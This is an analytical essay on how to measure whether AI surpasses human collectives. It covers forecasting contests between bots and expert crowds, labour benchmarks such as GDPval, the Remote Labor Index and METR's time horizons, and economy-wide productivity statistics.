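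The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the organisers replace task 2, the only one the experts won, with one that the AI wins by 0.10, the margin rises from 1.6 to 4.0. If the AI wins the replacement by 0.60 instead, the margin is only 1.7, which is below the threshold, because the lopsided result increases the spread more than it increases the lead.

A threshold of 2 is also too low for a family of five tasks. Chojecki describes it as roughly a 95% criterion, which is right for large samples, but the usual statistical cutoff for five tasks is 2.8. A careful version would fix the task list in advance, use the correct cutoff for that number of tasks, and require a minimum average lead.

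Chojecki's definition needs to be more precise about what the AI is compared with. It allows comparison with expert ensembles "or best-in-class automated baselines", so an AI could in principle count as superintelligent by beating other software. It also doesn't specify how many people are in an ensemble or how they organise themselves, so an ensemble might be three specialists working for an afternoon or an entire research institute.

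AAI-5 has further requirements, including one on the pace of self-improvement. A system that beat every human institution would not qualify if its gains were slowing in most families of tasks, which would be a false negative for anyone asking whether AI had surpassed humanity. Chojecki also proves that an AI at level 3 will eventually reach level 5 under certain conditions, but one condition is that every margin below the threshold keeps growing at some minimum rate, which comes close to assuming the result. The paper's demonstrations use synthetic data, so the margin over real teams of experts has yet to be measured.

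## Forecasting contests between AI and human crowds

Forecasting avoids some of the problems of putting people and machines on one scale. Both sides answer the same questions about the future, and their forecasts are scored against what happens. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so humanity doesn't automatically get full marks, as it does on most exams, and no answer key can leak into an AI system's training data. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute have been comparing AI with skilled groups of people since 2024. AI lost clearly at first, but by mid-2026 the best systems were doing about as well as the best human groups.

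### Why a crowd beats its typical member

Forecasters call the squared-difference score described earlier the Brier score, and they average it over many questions. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. If 70% is the true chance, nobody can expect to do better than 0.21. Brier scores therefore depend on how predictable the questions are, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered the same questions or their scores are corrected for difficulty.

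Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves the score. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 0.75, which scores 0.0625. The general rule is

score of the average forecast = average of the individual scores − variance of the forecasts

Each forecast is 0.15 from the average, so the variance is 0.0225, and 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. The gain would be the same if the event didn't happen. The average forecast can never score worse than the members' mean score, though it can score worse than the best member, who scored 0.01 in this example.

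Most of the gain from averaging forecasts comes from the first few people. If each person's forecast typically misses the best possible estimate by 0.2, and the misses are independent, these errors add 0.04 to an individual's expected score, 0.004 to that of a ten-person average, and practically nothing to that of an average of eight billion people. Averaging ten people's forecasts therefore gives 90% of the benefit of averaging everyone's.

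Larger crowds don't correct errors that everyone shares, such as those caused by a misleading poll they have all read. Averaging also gives little weight to rare knowledge. If one person in a million knows that an event will happen, her forecast barely changes the average. Most of the crowd must be roughly right for the average to be accurate, whereas a mathematical problem is solved once any member finds the answer.

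### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus compares a team of ten "Pros", whom it selects for their forecasting record and clear reasoning, with a team of ten bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and submit forecasts without human help. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers early 2026, when both teams answered 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to company flotations. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten bots from a field of 173 by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get into the team through lucky guesses on the 99.

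On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's score was

100 × ln(B ÷ P)

where B and P are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots' figure was about 18% lower, for example 66% when the Pros said 80%. A positive score means that the bots did better.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
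|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a gap of 0.26 points between the two teams. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The contest is too small to detect a modest lead, so this result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring round's margin of error implies that the score varied by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, Metaculus would need about 2,600 questions, or 26 rounds of the present size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of one point.

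The same calculation for April to June 2025 gives a variation of about 42 points, so the two teams' forecasts have become much more alike. Both may have moved closer to the truth, or the Pros may have started using the same AI models as the bots.

People still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The bots' team score was still close to the Pros', which suggests that the bots gained more from averaging. This would make sense if the Pros' forecasts had less variance because they could see their teammates' views.

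When Wilson expanded the team to pool all 274 bots in the summer round, its score fell to −12.08. Adding weak forecasters increases the variance among forecasts, but it can increase the average error by more.

### A bot wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament that ranks people and bots individually, on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, 1,130 people took part. People finished first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville (2026), who has worked with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot was in the lead and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on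 AI to predict the future* (2026). This was the first time an AI had won the Cup. The 15% forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.72.

This was a victory over the best individual human entrant, not a human collective, because the Cup doesn't combine its human entrants into a team. A crowd can be much harder to beat than its members. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The community prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

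Luck also matters a lot over fifty questions. Of the ten best human forecasters in the spring, only two were in the top ten midway through the summer. The comparison between ten Pros and ten bots is better evidence about collectives than a single winner's result, although it attracts less attention.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench* (2024) began with 1,000 automatically generated questions. Researchers put 200 of them to AI models, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model, and the benchmark still uses their median forecast as its main human standard.

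AI overtook the public at forecasting well before it caught up with the experts. The public's median forecast fell from second to 22nd place in the year to October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. A claim in 2025 that AI "beats the crowd" could therefore have been true of the public but false of the superforecasters.

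A reader commenting on that Forecasting Research Institute post objected that comparing a single model with the median of many people's forecasts was unfair, since the median is usually more accurate than any one person's forecast. The leading entries have since addressed much of this problem by combining several models.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values of about 0.15.

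Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions drawn from statistical data. Early leads can disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead on that leaderboard in March, but only one was in April.

The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that they and the newest models have no questions in common, so the benchmark corrects each score for question difficulty. A score of 0.10 on hard questions can therefore be better than 0.08 on easy ones. Epoch AI's index links models in a similar way and depends on the same kind of assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and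 it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also criticises the old baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the benchmark's organisers acknowledge the problem too. It adds that an AI that follows market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, even when traders are overreacting to the news.

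Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Entrants see the current market price or crowd forecast for these questions, so they can match the market by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market would pass a 5% test by luck. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Their near-tie on these questions may therefore show mainly that both stayed close to a price set by a much larger crowd.

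### AI in the human crowd, and people in the AI

Metaculus (2025) lets human contestants use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. The Pros do use them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' analyses. The review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Current models might help more, or the best forecasters might benefit less than the people in that experiment did.

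This makes the near-tie of 2026 hard to interpret. We would expect it if AI had caught up with unaided professionals, but also if AI had overtaken them and the Pros were keeping level by consulting it. In the second case, the contest would keep producing ties however good the bots became.

The bots also draw on human judgement. Metaculus' rules for its 2024 bot tournament allowed them to use any public forecast, including those on Metaculus itself. An AI that reads polls, expert commentary and market prices before answering starts from the collective judgement it is supposed to beat. Banning these sources would be unrealistic, because human forecasters read them too. But with these sources allowed, a narrow win would show that AI can improve on the human consensus, not that it could win without access to it.

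ForecastBench's old baseline has the advantage that people who made their forecasts in 2024 cannot have used the AI models of 2026. Genewein and colleagues similarly propose freezing the human side's technology at its 2010 level. With a fixed baseline, however, people and AI no longer answer the same questions. A new round would fix this, but the human forecasters would probably rely more on AI unless the organisers found a way to prevent it.

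### Knowledge that contests leave out

One spring question on Metaculus was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Some Tesla employees must have had a very good idea of the figure before it came out, so humanity as a whole knew much more about the answer than the ten Pros did. The same is true of many questions about company plans, court rulings and government decisions. An AI can outperform the Pros on such questions and still fall far short of what people collectively know.

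Prediction markets can capture some of this private information, because people who have it can profit by trading on it. That makes the market price a better stand-in for humanity than a panel of ten. But many insiders can't legally trade or don't bother, and a large market can still forecast less accurately than a small team. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Sixteen races on one night are weak evidence, since a polling error can affect many of them at once, and Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters.

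Market prices are becoming a less purely human judgment too. Astral Codex Ten describes a man who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market, and that rival AIs were now competing with it. If bots correct the prices, a later bot that fails to beat the market may be losing to other bots.

### When better forecasting becomes impossible

An AI could be far more intelligent than humanity and still tie with ten professionals if the future is hard enough to predict. No forecaster can beat another at predicting fair coin tosses. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argue that most of the remaining error in geopolitical forecasting comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already near the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform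 trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events like elections.

The results so far fit this prediction, but they also fit a steady improvement that has only just reached the human level. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within about two years. If scores stop improving at the human level, forecasting will have reached a kind of saturation, and a tie will be weak evidence about which side is more intelligent. A clear and lasting win by AI would be more informative because it would show that people had not been at the limit.

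Even then, the win would apply only to the kinds of questions that contests ask, which mostly resolve within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats top people on these. He reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, and that researchers believed it still trailed the best superforecasters. Governments and companies often need answers to conditional questions to predict the effects of their decisions.

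Human and AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, within the year. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, followed in November and was found with AI. Combining human and AI forecasts doesn't help when both make the same mistake, which is a reason to be cautious about any forecast of when AI will surpass humanity.

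Forecasting is also only one skill. Much of humanity's collective ability lies in designing, building and organising things, and a team can estimate well whether a vaccine will pass its trials without being able to develop one. Contests of this kind involve little division of labour. Ten people who discuss a question for three days lack the hundreds of specialists and internal data sources of an intelligence agency or a central bank.

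### A fairer contest

Forecasting is still the best existing model for a contest between AI and a human collective. It meets most of the six requirements set out at the start. The organisers can name both sides, set the rules for tools, and draw the questions at random from a large pool. The scoring formula measures the margin of victory, and neither side can train on the answers. An AI developer can improve its score only by making better forecasts or copying better ones.

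An improved contest would give the same few thousand questions to four groups: AI systems alone, skilled people without AI, skilled people with AI, and a prediction market. Supervising the unaided group for several days would be expensive, and its members might be out of practice at working without AI. The organisers would record the market price before any entrant saw it, so that copying would be easy to detect.

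Comparing the first two groups would show whether AI had overtaken unaided people. Comparing AI alone with people who use it would be a small version of the "human obsolescence" test that Genewein and colleagues considered. If neither the people with AI nor the market outperformed AI alone over thousands of questions, human judgement would have stopped adding anything measurable to AI on questions of this type. The organisers could then repeat the contest with teams of 100 and 1,000 people, and with questions about specialised fields, to see whether a larger or better-informed collective changed the result.

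## Benchmarks built from paid work

People's jobs draw on thousands of skills besides forecasting. Three groups of researchers have tested AI on the kind of work that professionals do for pay. GDPval compares an AI model's work with an expert's. The Remote Labor Index checks whether a client would accept an AI's version of a whole freelance project, and METR's time horizon measures an AI's ability in hours of human work. Hours are the most tempting unit to extrapolate, because a forecaster can extend the trend from one person's week of work to the output of an entire research field.

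### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) around the occupations that earn the most in the United States and chose its tasks in three steps.

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.
2. Within each sector, they took the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay, up to five per sector. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones. A language model did the classifying.
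3. They asked experienced members of each occupation to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished work that the expert produced.

The resulting benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. The experts had an average of 14 years' experience, and a typical task took seven hours. An occupation can qualify even if 40% of its work is done away from a computer, so a model could win on every task and still be unable to do a large part of the job.

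Another expert in the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. The researchers graded 220 of the tasks this way. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which the grader rates its work at least as good as the human expert's.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first results, 47.6%. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error could be as much as seven points, so the score was consistent with a tie. These results are also for 2025 models, which AI companies have since replaced several times. Even then, GPT-5's score rose by five points when a prompt told it to check its work carefully.

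Graders often disagree about which piece of work is better. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Suppose that one piece is always truly better and that each grader independently picks it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. If an AI's work were better on every task, graders this unreliable would give it a win rate of only 82%. They would probably agree more often if the AI's lead were large, so 82% isn't a fixed ceiling. But when a model passes 90% would depend partly on the graders. The blinding was also imperfect, since OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

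Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the win rate has no upper limit because a stronger model could replace the human expert as the standard. The benchmark would then remain useful to developers but would no longer compare AI with people.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects from the freelance market, in 23 fields including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The average project therefore took a professional about 25 hours and cost about $580.

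The agent has to complete each project by itself, and evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, describes a three-point scale on which the AI's work fails, meets or exceeds the standard. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

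When the index began, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Decoder reports that by July 2026 the best rate was 16.1%, for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%. Evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so its rate is based on 35 successes out of 218. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

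In autumn 2025, the best AI matched professionals on almost half of the paid tasks in one benchmark but on only one in forty projects in the other. Part of the gap comes from the type of work, since many of the second benchmark's freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio. Project length may also explain some of it. If a project has five parts and the AI has an independent 47.6% chance of doing each one acceptably, the whole project will be acceptable only 2.4% of the time. A forecast that AI will "match professionals at paid work" could therefore resolve years earlier on one benchmark than on the other.

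Scale Labs reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 16%, they would agree only 73% of the time by chance, so measuring agreement again now would be much more informative.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. In the procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, human contractors first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The contractors are skilled professionals with about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours count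 as four hours. Next, an AI agent tries each task six times and a program checks its answers. METR then fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the examiners' curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

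A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

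*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported the first published horizon for a leading model, about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

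METR updated its tests in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures agree with the first result, because the horizon grew from 50 minutes to 40 hours, or 5.6 doublings, in the 20 months between the two measurements.

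The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the contractors were unusually fast or slow, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

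### A research field's worth of hours

It is natural to ask when the trend reaches the standard proposed by Genewein and colleagues, who want a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Ten thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the wait is

doubling time × log2(target in hours ÷ 40)

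Reaching 200 million hours takes 22.3 doublings. The table gives the dates for this and other targets, using METR's newest and original doubling times.

| Human labour | Hours | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for a year | 2,000 | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| One person for ten years | 20,000 | 9.0 | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
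| 10,000 experts for ten years | 200 million | 22.3 | mid-2033 | late 2039 |
| Everyone alive for a year | 16 trillion | 38.5 | mid-2038 | mid-2049 |

An AI's horizon would have to double every 2.7 months to reach 200 million hours by the end of 2031, within Musk's Davos deadline. With so many doublings, small errors in the rate add up, and one extra month per doubling delays the date by almost two years. If the starting horizon is 2.3 times too long or too short, the date moves by only four to eight months.

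Other extrapolations stop far short of the research field's total of 100,000 working years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extends the trend to tasks that take a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends it to tasks that take one working year and warns that its dates are not a forecast of AI replacing products.

The 200 million hours also don't fit METR's definition of a long task, which requires that nobody can easily split the task into independent pieces. Under that definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas a long debugging job counts as long because each repair reveals the next fault. Ten thousand experts can finish in ten years only because they split up the work. A single task of 200 million hours that couldn't be split would take one person 100,000 years.

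Suppose instead that the field's longest indivisible piece of work is a three-month project of 500 hours. At the fast rate, AI's horizon would reach that length around the end of 2027, and developers could then run thousands of copies in parallel. If the longest piece is one scientist's ten-year struggle with a single idea, the date is mid-2029. The same ten years of research can therefore give a date in 2027, 2029 or 2033, depending on how we count the hours. Even at the earliest date, AI could do the pieces only half the time, and somebody would still have to choose them, notice when one result makes another project pointless, and fit everything together.

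Nobody has measured how long humans take on a task of that size either. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take humans eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. At $100 an hour, timing 10,000 experts on one ten-year problem would cost $20 billion. The result would arrive in 2036 at the earliest and provide only one of the dozens of points needed for a curve.

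The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this with results for 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond a working week. Progress could become easier if a system that can plan a year's work can also plan a decade's.

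### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

Benchmark designers need tasks that they can describe completely and mark consistently. A program must be able to mark METR's standard tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. GDPval's requests include all the necessary context, but in many jobs much of the work is finding out what somebody wants.

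METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

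Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reported in September that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. He also estimates that by September the best models' extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

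Going from 12 minutes to 200 million hours takes 29.9 doublings, which moves the date to late 2035 at the fast rate and spring 2044 at the slow one. Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the benchmark trend. His comparison has weaknesses. He had to infer the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's capability index, and some requests at a company may be impossible for anyone, which would make the AI look worse than it is. Still, a forecaster who uses METR's horizon to predict what AI will do in a laboratory should expect the horizon there to be much shorter.

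### How long the tests will last

METR's previous suite was close to saturation in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR labelled any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. When few tasks are too hard for the best models, the result also depends more on the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

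The new suite has much longer tasks, but they may soon be too short to measure the best models. At the current rate, the time horizon will reach a working month, 167 hours, by the summer of 2027. To keep measuring it, METR would need many tasks longer than a month, with reliable human completion times. A forecasting question that closes in 2031 and relies on the time horizon therefore depends on tasks that nobody has written yet.

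The Remote Labor Index leaves more room for improvement, since AI still fails most of its projects. But the best AI success rate rose more than sixfold between the launch and July 2026, and another sixfold rise would bring it close to 100%. Progress usually slows near the top of a percentage scale, where the hardest projects remain. Even so, whether AI will complete at least half of the projects by the end of 2027 would be a better forecasting question than any with a 2031 date. Whoever writes the question would have to specify the version of the index and arrange for someone to grade the projects.

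### The expert works alone

All three benchmarks compare AI with one professional at a time. GDPval's experts are experienced but not necessarily the best in their fields. METR's contractors know little about the project before they start, and METR compares them to new hires. The people who normally do such work would often be faster.

GDPval could easily fix some of this by commissioning ten experts for each task and comparing the AI's work with the best of their ten results. An AI exactly as good as a typical expert would beat one expert half the time, but it would produce the best of the eleven pieces of work only 9% of the time. Taking the best result is the "best individual" rule for combining people's efforts. It would raise the standard considerably but would not test how well people work together.

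GDPval explicitly excludes tasks that require communication between people. Its tasks total roughly 9,000 hours of work and the Remote Labor Index's about 6,000, so eight professionals could complete both benchmarks in a year without meeting. An airliner, by contrast, takes many years and thousands of engineers, who spend much of their effort making sure one team's wing fits another team's fuselage.

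### Do enough occupations add up to an economy?

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that an organisation consists of people doing jobs. If an AI does every job at least as well as the people who hold it, a company could replace all its employees with copies of the AI and perform no worse. Tests against whole companies would then be unnecessary, because a broad sample of occupations would approximate all the mental work in the economy. GDPval comes closest to such a sample. Its tasks cover most of the work activities that the US Department of Labor lists for each of the 44 occupations.

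An AI that won nearly every comparison in all 44 of GDPval's occupations would have a breadth that no single person has, which is a good reason not to dismiss the benchmark as a collection of office exercises. But doing every job also means working with other people, including negotiating, delegating, and telling a manager that the plan won't work, and GDPval largely leaves this out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

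Reliability is another obstacle. If a project has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed only 37% of the time. People make mistakes too, but companies employ reviewers and inspectors to catch them. A benchmark of separate tasks doesn't show whether copies of an AI would catch one another's mistakes.

The sample also represents what employers pay for rather than the most difficult things people can do together. Most wages go to work that millions of people can already do, while the few thousand people who develop new vaccines hardly affect the total. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP because AI's impact is so uneven. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and materials science. They have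 an interest in promoting it, and leaving out sectors like government and property makes it a worse approximation of the economy. But their fields may be a better test of whether AI outdoes humanity, because large groups of specialists in those fields achieve things no individual could.

Researchers could test both the premise and the inference in the defenders' argument. The premise is that AI can do each job in an organisation. This was still false at Epoch AI in November 2026, when none of the six models that Hong tested met its employee standard. The inference is that an organisation of such AIs would perform as well as an organisation of people. To test it, researchers could pay architecture firms for complete building designs, give the same briefs to teams of AI agents, and have clients choose between the designs without knowing who made them. If AIs that matched individual architects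 also matched the firms, a cheap benchmark of single jobs could reasonably replace an expensive contest with organisations.

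## Economy-wide measures

Benchmarks of single jobs leave out most of the negotiation, inspection and management that a country's output also depends on. If AI exceeded everything people can do together, the effects should eventually show up in statistics on growth, productivity and pay. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a "productivity paradox" in which AI surpasses people on one benchmark after another while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly.

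### Four candidate statistics

World output is the GDP of all countries added together, usually in "real" terms, which means after removing the effect of rising prices. Total factor productivity (TFP) covers the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain:

TFP growth = output growth − labour share × growth in labour − capital share × growth in capital

The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay, and the capital share is the rest. If output grows 3%, working hours 0.5% and capital 4%, and the labour share is 60%, TFP grows 3 − 0.3 − 1.6 = 1.1%. Economists often treat TFP as a measure of technological progress, but AI could transform an economy without raising TFP, because chips and data centres count as capital. If companies bought enough of them to expand the capital stock by 30% in a year, the purchases would add 12 points to output growth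 and nothing to TFP.

AI's share of cognitive work sounds closest to Musk's claim, but no official body publishes it.

| Statistic | Who publishes it | First figure | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | International Monetary Fund and World Bank, from national accounts | Months after the year ends | For several years |
| TFP | National agencies, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Months after the year ends | In later releases |
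| Labour share (US) | Bureau of Labor Statistics, every quarter | One to three months after the quarter | In later releases |
| AI's share of cognitive work | AI companies, about themselves | Irregular | No fixed rule |

In their headline figures for world growth, the International Monetary Fund converts currencies according to what they buy at home, while the World Bank uses market exchange rates, so the two figures can differ by half a percentage point for the same year.

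### Productivity in 2026

The newest American figures cover labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first estimate, from 5 November. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 4.9% on 8 December, mainly because output was stronger than first estimated. Both are annualised rates, so 4.9% means output per hour rose about 1.2% in three months. The revision also changed a 0.3% rise in manufacturing productivity to a 0.5% fall. A forecasting question on whether productivity growth would exceed 4% would resolve no using the November estimate and yes using the December one, so it would need to specify which release counts.

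One quarter of fast productivity growth is weak evidence of an AI boom. Productivity last grew faster in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, American productivity rose 2.4%, up from the 2.1% reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was therefore close to the average since 1947, 2.2%, in the year when AI caught up with professional forecasters.

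The labour share was more unusual, falling to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year after inflation, much less than output per hour. AI may have contributed, but the statistic can't separate its effect from those of market power, trade or weak bargaining by workers. All the official statistics have this attribution problem.

### Bottlenecks

Output can stay modest even if AI is far ahead of people. Suppose a company makes drugs in two steps. AI designs a drug, which takes a day, and people then test it, which takes another day. If AI becomes a thousand times faster, the two days shrink to 1.001 days, and the company's output less than doubles. In general, if A is the AI input and H the human input, output is their harmonic mean:

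Y = 2 ÷ (1/A + 1/H)

With A and H both at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 1,000 gives 2 ÷ 1.001 = 1.998, and no increase in A can bring output to 2.

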